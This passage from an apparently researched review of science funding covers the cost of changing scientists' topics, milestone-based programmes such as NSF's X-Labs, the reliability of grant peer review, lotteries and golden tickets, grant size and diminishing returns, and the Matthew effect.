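Energy technology often meets these conditions because a new device can take years to develop and needs expensive equipment before anyone can sell it. The conditions don't justify using the model for all of science.

### The price of changing a scientist's topic

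NIH also chooses some topics, but has less control over the resulting research. It issues calls for proposals on narrow subjects, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each call. Scientists then decide whether to apply and what to propose.

Kyle Myers used 453 of these calls from 2006 to 2009 to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study. He measured how closely each call matched scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. Scientists were much more responsive to calls close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association, which published the study.

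The estimate is of how much extra money would offset the distance between a scientist's work and a call's topic. Suppose 5% of scientists whose work closely matches a $1 million call apply for it, but only 2% of those whose work is a little further from its topic do. If 5% of the second group would apply for a call worth $3 million, it takes an extra $2 million to offset the extra distance. Myers's model is more complicated because scientists also consider how many rivals will apply.

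Myers calculates that a scientist would change the direction of their work by 30% only if they expected about $4 million in funding. None of NIH's common types of grant pays that much. Yet he says that changes of this size are common in the data, so scientists must often change direction for reasons other than the money offered in a single call for proposals.

His 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives another figure. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he calls a "qualitatively small difference", would take four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies initial funding of about $333,000 a year.

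Myers also tested whether winning a grant changes what scientists do. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years. A temporary effect may be enough for a funder that wants a particular question answered, but one trying to build a lasting field would probably have to keep paying.

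Even so, Myers (2020) concludes in *The Elasticity of Science* that the calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. In the draft, he thought the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal. But the benefit is partly a selection effect. A productive biologist who answers a call on opioids has less time for what she would otherwise have studied, so science as a whole gains only if the opioid work is worth more.

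These figures describe established biomedical scientists deciding whether to enter an NIH call. An ARPA-style programme can avoid some of the cost by recruiting companies or people who already work on the problem, but then it changes fewer people's topics. Another approach would be to fund the change of topic itself. In 2019 Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change a laboratory's focus.

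### When should the funder choose the goal?

A directed programme can also coordinate work that independent scientists would not coordinate themselves. A new battery may need a better electrode, a better electrolyte and a way to manufacture both. A chemist who applies for a project grant has little reason to design an electrode around another team's unfinished electrolyte. A programme director can fund all three teams, make them share results and move money to whichever part is delaying the others. The programme's end date also forces a decision about whether the approach has worked, which a series of separately renewed grants may never do.

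A director who chooses the wrong goal misdirects every team at once. Under open competition, thousands of scientists make their own guesses about what to study, and some will be right even if most are wrong. A director can fund rival methods, but this does not help if the goal is impossible or no longer matters by the time someone reaches it. Governments may also choose goals for political reasons. An unexpected discovery outside the programme's scope may get no support, however important it is.

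Directed funding is most useful when outsiders can see that a problem is neglected and can describe what a solution would do. If they can only say that a field seems promising, they have less reason to overrule the people working in it.

### Milestones as a metric

A citation target rewards a scientist for what other people do with her paper, often years later, whereas a milestone rewards a team for passing a test by a certain date. The team and the funder agree on the test beforehand. For example, a transistor might have to withstand 1,200 volts for 1,000 hours at 150°C. An engineer can check this without waiting for citations, and the laboratory's fame doesn't affect the result.

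A team can still game a milestone. It can propose something it has almost finished, or make a hundred transistors and submit the best one. If the agreement leaves out cost, it can also meet the voltage target with a design that costs too much to manufacture. Goodhart's law applies to milestones as it does to citations, although a director who understands the technology and visits the laboratory is more likely to notice the gaming.

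Milestones can also narrow the research. A team may ignore an unexpected result because following it up brings no reward. In Manso's model, a scientist who had to keep to her proposed method had no reason to try an uncertain one. A milestone leaves the team free to change methods if it specifies the transistor's performance rather than how to grow the crystal. Allowing teams to renegotiate milestones restores some freedom, but it also lets struggling teams ask for an easier test.

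### NSF's X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly gives grants to university researchers, is trying milestone-based funding on a much larger scale. In December 2025, it announced Tech Labs, a scheme for full-time teams working on technical problems that universities and companies cannot easily solve (NSF, 2025). It invited the first proposals in May 2026, under the new name X-Labs, and has committed $1.5 billion to the scheme over the next decade.

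The idea came partly from the Institute for Progress. *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the think tank's co-founder Caleb Watney proposed 25 independent "X-Labs" in August 2025, each receiving $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years. Watney shares the worry that short grants encourage short-term work. In Heterodox STEM, Jennifer Woods, who helps university researchers find funding, describes the think tank's influence on NSF and urges scientists to respond to the agency's consultations whether or not they like its plans.

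In X-Labs, NSF picks a broad topic and each team proposes its own mission within it. Reviewers give roughly equal weight to the team and the mission, so this directed programme also selects partly on people, as person-based awards do. The table shows the phases in NSF's call for proposals.

| Phase | Length | Maximum funding | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: planning | 9 to 12 months | $1.5 million | NSF decides which teams enter Phase 1 |
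| 1: main research | 24 to 36 months | $50 million a year | NSF decides which teams enter Phase 2 |
| 2: continued support | Variable | No figure announced | The team finds other support, finishes its mission or, in some cases, gets a Phase 3 |

NSF pays only after it accepts that a team has completed a milestone. In Phase 1, teams earn regular payments through "Reporting Milestones", which cover quarterly reports and meetings. They should earn substantially more in total from "Progress Milestones", which require measurable results, mainly technical ones. NSF wants teams to set ambitious targets and expects even good teams to miss some. A team can enter Phase 2 without meeting all of them.

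But a missed milestone still costs the team money. Suppose it can choose between an easy milestone with a 90% chance of success and a hard one with a 40% chance, each worth $2 million. The easy one brings in $1.8 million on average, and the hard one $0.8 million. The hard milestone would have to pay $4.5 million to match the easy one's average. Unless NSF pays more for hard milestones or rejects easy ones, a team with salaries to cover has a strong reason to choose the easy one.

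X-Labs also gives researchers more control than the ARPA model does. By Phase 1, a lab must be able to make research decisions in "days not weeks", and to spend money, hire staff and change its technical approach without permission from a parent institution. NSF can renegotiate milestones and must approve changes in senior staff, but it does not direct the work day to day as an ARPA-E programme director might. The call excludes incremental improvements and technologies that already attract substantial private investment. These exclusions closely match the conditions that Azoulay, Fuchs and their co-authors set for the ARPA model.

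Watney told Zhang that choosing the right team matters more when awards are this large, and that NSF would have to oversee the labs while leaving them room to work. A three-year Phase 1 at the maximum rate would cost $150 million, so the whole budget would cover ten such awards with nothing left for Phase 2. In December 2025 NSF planned to take one or two teams per topic into the main phase. It has since announced five topics, so that plan would produce five to ten labs.

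NSF expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, but the first proposals were not due until July. R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* gives December as the planned start of Phase 0. As of 24 November, NSF had named no winners on its page about the initiative. Proposals for two more topics are due in January and February 2027, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF X-Labs Initiative*.

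The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) supports X-Labs as a test of larger research teams. Watney also calls X-Labs an experiment, and says it must be able to fail. He wants NSF to collect data that would show whether the labs do better than ordinary grants would have. The Office of Metascience, which NSF announced in October 2026 to study new ways of reviewing and funding research, could do this. Teams that complete Phase 0 but do not reach Phase 1 might serve as a comparison group, but there will be few of them, and NSF will already have judged them less promising than the winners.

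## How well grant review picks good research

ARPA-E's directors can overrule their reviewers, but at most public funders the reviewers' scores largely decide who gets a grant. Relying on scores makes sense only if other reviewers would have given similar ones and if higher-scoring proposals lead to better research. Reviewers often disagree, and researchers still debate how well scores predict results.

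### From proposal to funding decision

NIH sends each application to a study section, a committee of scientists from a particular field. A few members write critiques and give preliminary scores. The committee then discusses the better-scoring half, and every member gives those applications a final score. NIH averages the final scores to get the panel mean, as Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* (2026) explains. For many grants, NIH also calculates a percentile, which shows how the application ranks against others.

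Each of NIH's 27 institutes and centres funds applications in order of score until its budget runs out, although its director can depart from the order (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*). One scientist may therefore receive about $600,000 a year while another with a nearly identical score gets nothing.

Discussion changes some of these results without clearly improving them. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which two randomly composed panels scored the same 65 proposals. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it. In panels modelled on NIH's, discussion made members of the same panel agree more but different panels agree less. Another study found that discussion moved about one application in ten across the funding line, more often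 down than up.

### How many reviewers are enough?

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects differences between proposals. The rest is noise from the reviewers, who may be strict, dislike the method or be tired. Suppose a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.2, which means the noise is four times as large as the variation between proposals. Averaging the scores of several independent reviewers reduces the noise without changing the variation between proposals. With three reviewers, the noise falls from 4 times that variation to 4/3, and the reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 4/3), or 0.43.

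The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer for any number of reviewers k and any single-reviewer reliability r:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k−1)·r)

| Reviewers | Reliability if one reviewer's is 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.83 |

Each extra review helps less than the one before but takes just as much work. NIH reviewed nearly 38,000 applications for R01s and equivalent grants in 2021. Using ten reviewers for each instead of three would have required about 266,000 more reviews. NSF, however, has apparently cut its minimum from three reviews per proposal to two and made panels optional in December 2025, according to Almeida (2026), writing on the blog of a company that sells services to grant applicants. In the example above, going from three reviews to two would lower the reliability from 0.43 to 0.33.

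The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors. If they all underrate unfamiliar methods, ten reviewers will underrate them more consistently than three.

Noise matters most near the cut-off. Graves and colleagues (2011) used scores from an Australian funder's panels to repeatedly simulate drawing different reviewers. Wang reports that 59% of the 620 funded grants lost their funding in some of the draws, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications won in every draw. Many of the winners therefore needed some luck with their reviewers. But the 59% includes grants that rarely lost as well as those that lost half the time, so it does not mean that most of the money went to the wrong people.

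### Do better scores lead to better research?

Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Gush, Jaffe and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output*, call it the largest and most thorough study they found of whether review scores predict results. On average, grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 7% fewer papers, 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer patents that built on the research. The pattern remained after Li and Agha adjusted for the scientist's publications, earlier grants, institution, career stage and type of degree.

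Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed only the grants in these data with the best 20% of scores. They found that scores within that group poorly distinguished productive grants from unproductive ones. They argued that this is the comparison that matters now, because NIH rarely funds grants outside the group.

Lauer and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion from 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants. They tested whether review scores could distinguish grants that produced a paper in the top 10% by citations from grants that did not. They measured this with the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen grant with such a paper had a better score than a randomly chosen grant without one. The result was 0.52, where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss and 1.00 is perfect prediction.

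These results are compatible. With data on 130,000 grants, Li and Agha could detect a modest difference in average output that would be almost useless for choosing between two particular applications, as committees must do near the cut-off.

All three studies followed only funded grants, which makes reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose that across all applicants, scores and later citations have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the funder supports only the best-scoring fifth and a researcher studies only those, the correlation falls to about 0.26, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. The reviewers are no worse, but the data now leave out the proposals they correctly marked as weak.

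Grants funded below the usual cut-off only partly solve the problem, because staff may have picked them for some special merit. In 2009 an economic stimulus law gave NIH extra money, and its heart, lung and blood institute funded 165 R01s that would normally have missed out. Wang reports that, after adjustment for field and age, these grants earned about as many citations per dollar as 458 grants above the cut-off, and the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison is too imprecise to show that the two groups were equally good.

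New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which supports basic research, kept records of its rejected applicants too. Its panels first read one-page proposals and reject 71% to 84% of them. The remaining teams write full proposals. Outside referees comment on these, the teams reply, and the panel ranks the proposals. Gush and colleagues followed the teams behind 1,263 full proposals from 2003 to 2008, of which 41% won funding. They examined how each team's later publications related to its earlier ones, its rank and whether it had won funding.

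Winning a grant was associated with 6% to 15% more publications and 22% to 26% more citation-weighted papers. But the researchers found no systematic evidence that a higher rank predicted success. They had planned to use the ranks to correct their estimate of the grant's effect for selection, but they found no selection effect.

The panels may still have made useful choices in the first round, when they rejected most applicants based on a single page. Gush and colleagues also counted everything a team published, whether or not it came from the proposed project, so their study is only a rough test of how well the panels judged each proposal. On balance, reviewers are probably better at telling strong proposals from weak ones than at ranking the strong ones.

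### Does review punish risk?

A panel might predict average results fairly well and still turn down the projects most likely to produce a breakthrough. Azoulay and Greenblatt looked for this pattern in R01 grant renewals. Their data cover 103,164 funding periods from 63,101 grants between 1980 and 2015. Science has no agreed measure of risk, so they used four, all based on the papers from a grant's first period. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the least risky tenth, using figures from the February 2025 version of their paper.

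| Measure | A grant counts as risky if | Drop in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | its most-cited and least-cited papers are far apart | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Disruption | later scientists cite one of its papers but not the work that paper built on | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Pivoting | its papers combine keywords that the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 | 15.2% |
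| Standing out | its papers combine keywords that appear together in no comparable NIH grant that year | 4.0 | 9.5% |

The four measures give consistent results, although each result could have another explanation. For example, two grants' best papers might both reach the 95th percentile for citations, while one grant's worst paper is at the 5th and the other's is at the 60th. The first grant counts as riskier, but its results are also worse, so a reviewer could prefer the second without disliking risk.

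Azoulay and Greenblatt also could not see who applied for renewal. A scientist who has moved to a new subject may prefer to apply for a new grant, which looks the same in the data as a rejection. But the study leaves out risky proposals that never won a first grant, so Azoulay and Greenblatt think the true penalty is probably larger.

They also concede that some penalty may be right, since a funder should not fund every risky project. But they suspect NIH's penalty is too large, because it is greatest where reviewers have the least information. It is larger for new investigators and, according to the paper's current abstract, tends to be larger for more novel research. Risky grants that won renewal also later received more citations in patents than safer ones, as one would expect if they had faced a stricter standard.

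Novelty itself was associated with a higher renewal rate. In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues (2016), however, reviewers gave lower scores to more novel proposals. The researchers controlled who reviewed what, so the lower scores were not due to novel proposals going to harsher reviewers. Timing may explain the difference, because reviewers of a first proposal have to guess whether a new idea will work, while reviewers of a renewal can look at the results.

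Lane and colleagues (2022) found that reviewers who saw a colleague's low score tended to lower their own by more than reviewers who saw a high score raised theirs. If one reviewer gives a proposal 9 out of 10 and another gives it 3, their average is likely to fall below 6 after they see each other's scores. This would help explain why discussion moves more applications down than up.

Even without discussion, averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Three scores of 7 beat a 10, a 6 and a 4. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) gave biomedical researchers hypothetical funding choices and found that they favoured projects on which reviewers disagreed. It calculates that following this preference would change about 10% of NIH's decisions near the cut-off. The experiment did not test whether the disputed projects would turn out better. A study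 of 49 journals found that reviewers disagreed about as much on novel papers as on conventional ones, so disagreement is not a reliable sign of novelty.

### Would track record be a better guide?

If proposals are hard to judge, a funder could look at applicants' past work. Győrffy, Herman and Szabó (2020), in *Research funding*, tested this with 42,905 reviews of 13,303 proposals to Hungary's main fund for basic research. They counted the papers each applicant later published in journals ranked in the top quarter of their field.

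Among funded applicants, reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.11 with this later output. The correlation was about 0.45 to 0.55 for the applicant's h-index at the time of applying, and 0.62 to 0.79 for the number of top-quarter papers they had published per year. Győrffy and colleagues repeated the analysis for rejected applicants, which avoids the problem of funded-only samples. In that group, the correlation was slightly higher for reviewers' scores (0.11 to 0.17) and slightly lower for track record (0.37 to 0.71).

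The comparison is a little unfair to the reviewers, because it uses their individual scores and a panel would average them. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.2, averaging three reviewers' scores would raise a correlation of 0.11 to about 0.16, which is still far below the figure for past papers.

But the test itself favours track record. It measures success by the number of papers published, and people who published many last year will usually publish many next year. They may run a large laboratory, work in a field where papers are short and frequent, or have benefited from earlier grants, none of which shows whether the proposed project is good. If a reviewer correctly spots a bad idea from a prolific professor, the test doesn't count that as a success, because the professor will publish plenty of other papers.

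A funder should also care about what its money changes. Suppose a professor will publish ten papers a year with or without the grant, while a newcomer will publish three with it and none without it. Track record correctly predicts that the professor will publish more, but the grant would add three papers a year if it went to the newcomer and none if it went to the professor. The Hungarian study cannot identify such cases. A rule based on past papers would also shut out people who have none and reward applicants for publishing more papers, whether or not the papers were worth writing.

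Track record is therefore good evidence that someone can finish research and get it published. Funders still need reviewers to judge whether the next project is worth doing, even if reviewers are not very good at it.

### Lotteries

If scores near the cut-off are mostly noise, a funder could draw lots among the proposals there. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove the weak proposals. With 100 applications and 20 grants, for example, a funder might support the top 10 outright, reject the bottom 70 and draw 10 winners from the 20 in between. Heyard and colleagues (2022), who studied Swiss proposals, recommend a draw among proposals whose ranks are too uncertain to tell apart.

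New Zealand's Health Research Council uses a ballot for one of its schemes after reviewers screen the applications. Wang reports that applicants to the scheme favour randomisation by about two to one. Scientists in another survey opposed a pure lottery but would accept one after peer review. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues that a lottery saves time and that luck has always played a part in choosing among proposals above a certain standard.

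A lottery also creates the random comparison that studies of HHMI lacked. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so any later difference between large groups of them is an effect of the grant. The main drawback is that a draw discards whatever information the scores still contain. Even weak information is worth using at that point, because the funder has already paid for the reviews.

### Directors' discretion

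A funder can instead let its staff depart from reviewers' scores, as ARPA-E does. Its directors favour proposals that divide reviewers and those that reviewers describe as creative. Goldstein and Kearney found encouraging short-term results, but these do not show that the directors chose better than a lottery or the panel's mean score would have. The directors also manage the projects afterwards, so the good results may come from their management.

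In August 2026, NIH proposed giving its staff more discretion in choosing which grants to fund. Reviewers would still score applications, but applicants and staff would see only a category: "most competitive" for the top 25%, "competitive" for the next 25% and "not discussed" for the rest. Mondaq reports that NIH wants staff to rely less on numerical rankings and give more weight to factors such as the agency's priorities. Critics worry that politics could influence funding decisions more easily.

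The categories are very broad, although there is a case for hiding differences that are too small to mean anything. NIH funded 13% of R01 applications in 2025. At that rate, about half of the "most competitive" group would miss out even if nobody else won, and the published results would not show why. Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, predicts that staff would build their own undocumented rankings from the written critiques. He also points out that scientists in the middle category could not tell whether their proposal had narrowly missed or needed a complete redesign. He wants NIH to publish the scores of all applications, including unfunded ones, which would also help researchers study the applicants NIH turns down.

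### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets each panel member fund one proposal that the others would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given reviewers this option in one of its programmes since 2017. The published study of the scheme used interviews and surveys about how grantees saw risk, so it cannot show whether the projects funded this way did better.

A reviewer who alone rates a proposal highly may know something that the average score hides, as supporters of funding such proposals assume, but might equally be the reviewer with the largest error. Testing this requires each reviewer's score for rejected proposals and a record of what became of the work. NIH's past data can't be used for this because, according to Azoulay and Greenblatt, the agency destroys individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality.

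Wang studied papers instead of grant proposals. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, publishes the scores of the papers it rejects as well as those it accepts. Wang took 10,625 papers it rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020 because its scoring scale was unusual. He then imagined the conference had extra places each year, equal to 10% of the papers it accepted, and compared ways of filling them.

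Wang's minority support rule, the one closest to a golden ticket, favours papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did. Suppose two rejected papers scored 8, 4 and 3 and 6, 5 and 4. Both average 5, but the rule picks the first because the gap between its top two scores is 4 points, compared with 1 point for the second. Wang adjusted the gap for the panel mean and the number of reviewers.

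He judged each rule by how often the papers it chose were cited within two years. A paper's citation percentile ranks it against all of that year's submissions. The table gives the difference between each rule's average percentile and the average expected from a lottery among the rejected papers.

| Rule for filling the extra places | Gain over a lottery (percentile points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
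| Highest panel mean | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Minority support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing by the panel mean beat choosing by minority support by 7.75 percentile points (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The gap was wider in the other periods and citation windows that Wang tried, reaching 12.15 points. Choosing by the highest single score did almost as well as the panel mean, but mostly because papers with one very high score tend to have higher averages. Adjusting for the average removed the highest score's advantage.

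Wang also compared pairs of rejected papers from the same year with the same mean panel score and number of reviewers. In each pair, only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance threshold. Among the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the average difference in citations was only 0.17 percentile points, with an interval of −2.60 to 2.76. The enthusiastic reviewer's score seems to have been useful as part of the average but to have added little beyond it.

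The study's main weakness is that none of its reviewers used a golden ticket. An ICLR reviewer can give high scores to several papers, but a reviewer with one ticket has to choose the proposal that most deserves it, and may draw on knowledge that a score does not capture. ICLR reviewers also read finished papers, whereas grant reviewers have to predict results, and a lone expert might have more of an advantage there.

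Wang also measured average citations, whereas supporters want golden tickets to find rare breakthroughs. A rule could produce many failures and one revolutionary paper and still look poor on this test. Two years is also a short time for unconventional work to gain recognition. Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The ranking of the rules held up under three different assumptions about the rest, but he acknowledges that the missing papers could in principle change the result.

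Even so, the study gives funders a useful comparison. An award made through a golden ticket could instead go to the proposal that just missed the cut-off, so anyone who proposes golden tickets should have to show that they do better than funding that proposal.

### What NSF is testing

NSF plans to try several of these ideas. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026), a memo from the agency's acting head, lists golden tickets, new measures of novelty and distributed review, in which applicants usually review one another's proposals. In August 2026, NSF released 12 calls for basic research worth over $1.5 billion in total. It said many of them would allow experiments with proposal design, award length, review methods and the speed of decisions.

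The Office of Metascience is meant to learn from such trials. NSF's *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* says the office will share its experiments and findings publicly. These are still mostly plans, and Wang notes that NSF's golden-ticket proposal came without any evaluation of outcomes.

Zhang (2026), in *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*, reports that some outside researchers doubt the agency's motives and fear that the office could weaken peer review and allow political interference in grants. Mary Feeney, who once ran NSF's science of science programme, told Zhang that many people at the agency probably do want such an office, but that it has to be independent and trusted.

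A convincing trial would be simple to design. NSF could choose at random which panels receive golden tickets and let the others fund the same number of extra proposals based on mean panel score. It would then have to follow all applicants, including rejected ones, long enough to see results. Wang adds that, before looking at the outcomes, an agency should decide how large a difference would matter.

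Measuring the results would be harder. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Evidence Plan* asks whether changes to review have reduced the burden on applicants and made the agency more efficient. NSF can find this out fairly quickly by counting hours and days. Faherty (2026) argues in *New Science's Report on the NSF* that it is currently impossible to judge most proposed reforms, partly because science has no widely accepted, rigorous measure of research quality. Without one, NSF could easily learn which kind of review is fastest and still not know which picks the best research.

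## Few large awards or many small ones

A funder that has ranked its applicants must still decide how much money to give each of them. With $10 million, it could give ten scientists $1 million each or a hundred scientists $100,000 each. HHMI and NSF's X-Labs concentrate their money on a few recipients, while Ioannidis considered giving everyone an equal share. The better choice depends on what a scientist would do with a little more money, which is easy to confuse with what she does with the money she already has.

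### Average and marginal returns

Suppose laboratory A publishes 20 papers a year on $1 million, an average of 2 per $100,000, and laboratory B publishes 6 on $400,000, an average of 1.5. If another $100,000 would let A publish one more paper and B two more, the funder should give it to B, despite A's higher average. Economists call this extra output the marginal return. Returns diminish when each additional dollar adds less than the one before.

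A simple formula describes this. A researcher with money m produces q × m^β, where q is her productivity and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly her returns diminish. Her next dollar adds β × q × m^(β−1). If the next dollar would add more in one laboratory than in another, the funder could increase total output by moving a dollar between them. At the best division, the next dollar therefore adds the same amount everywhere, which happens when:

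each researcher's money is proportional to q^(1/(1−β))

When β is 0.5, the exponent is 2, so a researcher who is twice as productive as another should get four times as much money. The table shows $1 million divided between two such researchers, with m in units of $100,000.

| Division | Output of the researcher with q = 2 | Output of the researcher with q = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the more productive one | 6.32 | 0 | 6.32 |
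| $800,000 and $200,000 | 5.66 | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| Equal shares | 4.47 | 2.24 | 6.71 |

Splitting the money equally loses about 5% of the best possible total, and giving it all to the better researcher loses about 11%. But diminishing returns alone do not justify anything close to an equal split. The researcher who is twice as productive should get 32 times as much as the other if β is 0.8, and about 2.4 times as much if β is 0.2.

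All of this assumes that the funder knows q. A funder that knows less about its applicants should divide its money more evenly. Suppose applicants' average productivity is 1.5, and reviewers score one applicant at 2 and another at 1. If the scores have a reliability of 0.43, as in the earlier example with three reviewers, the funder should expect only 43% of each score's distance from the average to reflect a real difference in productivity, so its best estimates are about 1.72 and 1.29. At a β of 0.5, the stronger applicant should then get about 1.8 times as much money, instead of the four times that would be right if the scores were exact. With a single reviewer and a reliability of 0.2, the ratio falls to 1.3.

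The formula also assumes that the first dollar is the most productive, which is wrong if research needs a minimum investment, such as the price of a whole telescope. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* lists telescopes, particle accelerators, supercomputers and large databases among the resources that science often needs. Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016), in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, conclude from earlier studies that research groups also seem to need at least five to eight members or so, but they find no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient.

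### What happens to output as grants grow

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, estimated a similar formula for 374 Canadian researchers. They compared the size of each researcher's grants from the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council (NSERC), beginning in 2002, with four measures of their publications from 2003 to 2006. The table gives the exponent b, which shows how output rises with funding across researchers. A researcher with twice as much money has about 32% more output if b is 0.4, and twice as much if b is 1.

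| Output counted | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations to those papers | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Fortin and Currie conclude that many small grants would achieve more than a few large ones. Their evidence is weaker for total citations than for some other outputs. None of the three exponents for total citations differs significantly from 1, so the large grants may have produced as many citations per dollar as the small ones.

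The results for researchers' best papers are better evidence for spreading money. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect their best paper to receive 58% more citations than the best paper of a researcher with an average grant. But the same money would support two researchers with average grants. The better-funded researcher's best paper received 14% fewer citations, on average, than the more cited of that pair's best papers, because researchers with the same funding vary so much in how often their best papers are cited.

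The exponent b can differ from β because researchers with large grants may also be more productive. In the division above, the researcher with $800,000 has four times as much money as the one with $200,000 and produces four times as much, so comparing them would give a b of 1, although each has a β of 0.5. A perfectly divided budget would therefore produce a b of 1, and a lower b suggests that the largest grants are too large. By this test, NSERC concentrated its money too much if the goal was papers in animal biology or ecology, but perhaps not if the goal was citations. A b below 1 could also mean that the large grants paid for costlier research, though Fortin and Currie think this mattered little at NSERC.

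They also followed the same researchers through the next four years. Those whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more than before. Comparing researchers with their own earlier records avoids most of the differences between people, and the result suggests that a modest increase in money had little effect. However, NSERC's grants were small by American standards, and it seems to have moved further towards large ones since. Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, find that NSERC's total funding has grown while the number of projects has fallen, especially after 2017.

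*The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* (Wahls, 2018) reports that 10% of NIH-funded investigators receive 40% of the agency's project grant money. Wahls, a biochemist arguing for reform, relies on NIH's own studies. The main one measured output by the relative citation ratio, which compares a paper's citations with those of other papers from its field and year. An extra dollar added the most output for investigators receiving about $400,000 a year, and only about 25% to 40% as much for those receiving $200,000 or $800,000.

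If many equally good researchers are waiting for money, a funder should choose the grant size with the highest average return, which is larger than the size at which the marginal return peaks. The $400,000 that Wahls calls the "sweet spot" is the marginal peak. Suppose a researcher's first $200,000 a year yields one paper, the second yields four, the third three and the fourth one. The marginal return peaks at $400,000, but $2.4 million would produce 30 papers if six researchers had $400,000 each, and 32 if four had $600,000 each.

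Wahls proposes limiting each investigator's funding to between $200,000 and $800,000. He calculates that these limits would have freed about $4.2 billion in 2015, enough to give $400,000 each to about 10,500 more people. The calculation assumes that the newcomers would do as well as the scientists who already have $400,000. NIH's reviewers had turned many of them down, and although reviewers are poor at ranking strong proposals, they were probably right about some of these applicants. In May 2017, NIH announced a milder limit, roughly equal to three R01s per investigator, which it expected to free money for about 1,600 new awards. It cancelled the plan a month later, which Wahls blames on pressure from well-funded scientists.

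*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019), the broadest survey of this research, includes 19 studies of grant size and scientific performance. In 17 of them, larger grants were associated with worse results, made no detectable difference, or brought gains that levelled off or shrank above some amount. The other two found that more funding was associated with more output, but did not look for a point at which the gains shrank.

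The 17 studies agree less than this count suggests. If larger grants make no difference, a funder should cut them, but if returns only diminish, the formula still gives the best researchers several times as much as the rest. The studies also disagree about the grant size at which gains shrink. One, which measured output by a laboratory's papers and the impact factors of their journals, found only modest gains above $250,000 to $300,000. Another, which counted citations to mental-health research, found diminishing returns for basic science only above about $4.5 million per grant. Of the survey's 24 studies of funding and performance, ten used simple correlations without adjusting for differences between researchers, and almost all relied on papers, citations or journal rankings. Most of the research in the survey concerns North America or biomedicine.

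Aagaard and colleagues found few researchers who argue outright for concentrating funding more. Those researchers say that large grants pay for shared equipment, attract talented staff and save reviewers' time. Studies of centres of excellence, which receive very large grants, partly support this. In Japan, such grants were associated with more output in four of eight fields. In Scandinavia, though, less recognised groups seemed to gain more from them than groups that were already very successful.

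### What an early win does to a career

A funder usually estimates a scientist's productivity from her past output, which depends partly on her past funding. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described a related problem, in which well-known scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for the same contribution, and the credit brings further success. He called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to those who already have.

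The Matthew effect is hard to tell apart from talent, because talented people also tend to keep winning. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, separated the two with data on the Veni, a Dutch grant of up to €250,000 for scientists who have recently finished a PhD. The grant goes to all applicants who score above a fixed cut-off. Scientists just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, so a sharp difference between them in later years is probably due to winning. This method is called regression discontinuity.

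Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more research money than the narrow losers, not counting the Veni itself, so the grant seems to have helped them win later grants. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%). But there was no jump in their papers, citations or h-indices at the cut-off.

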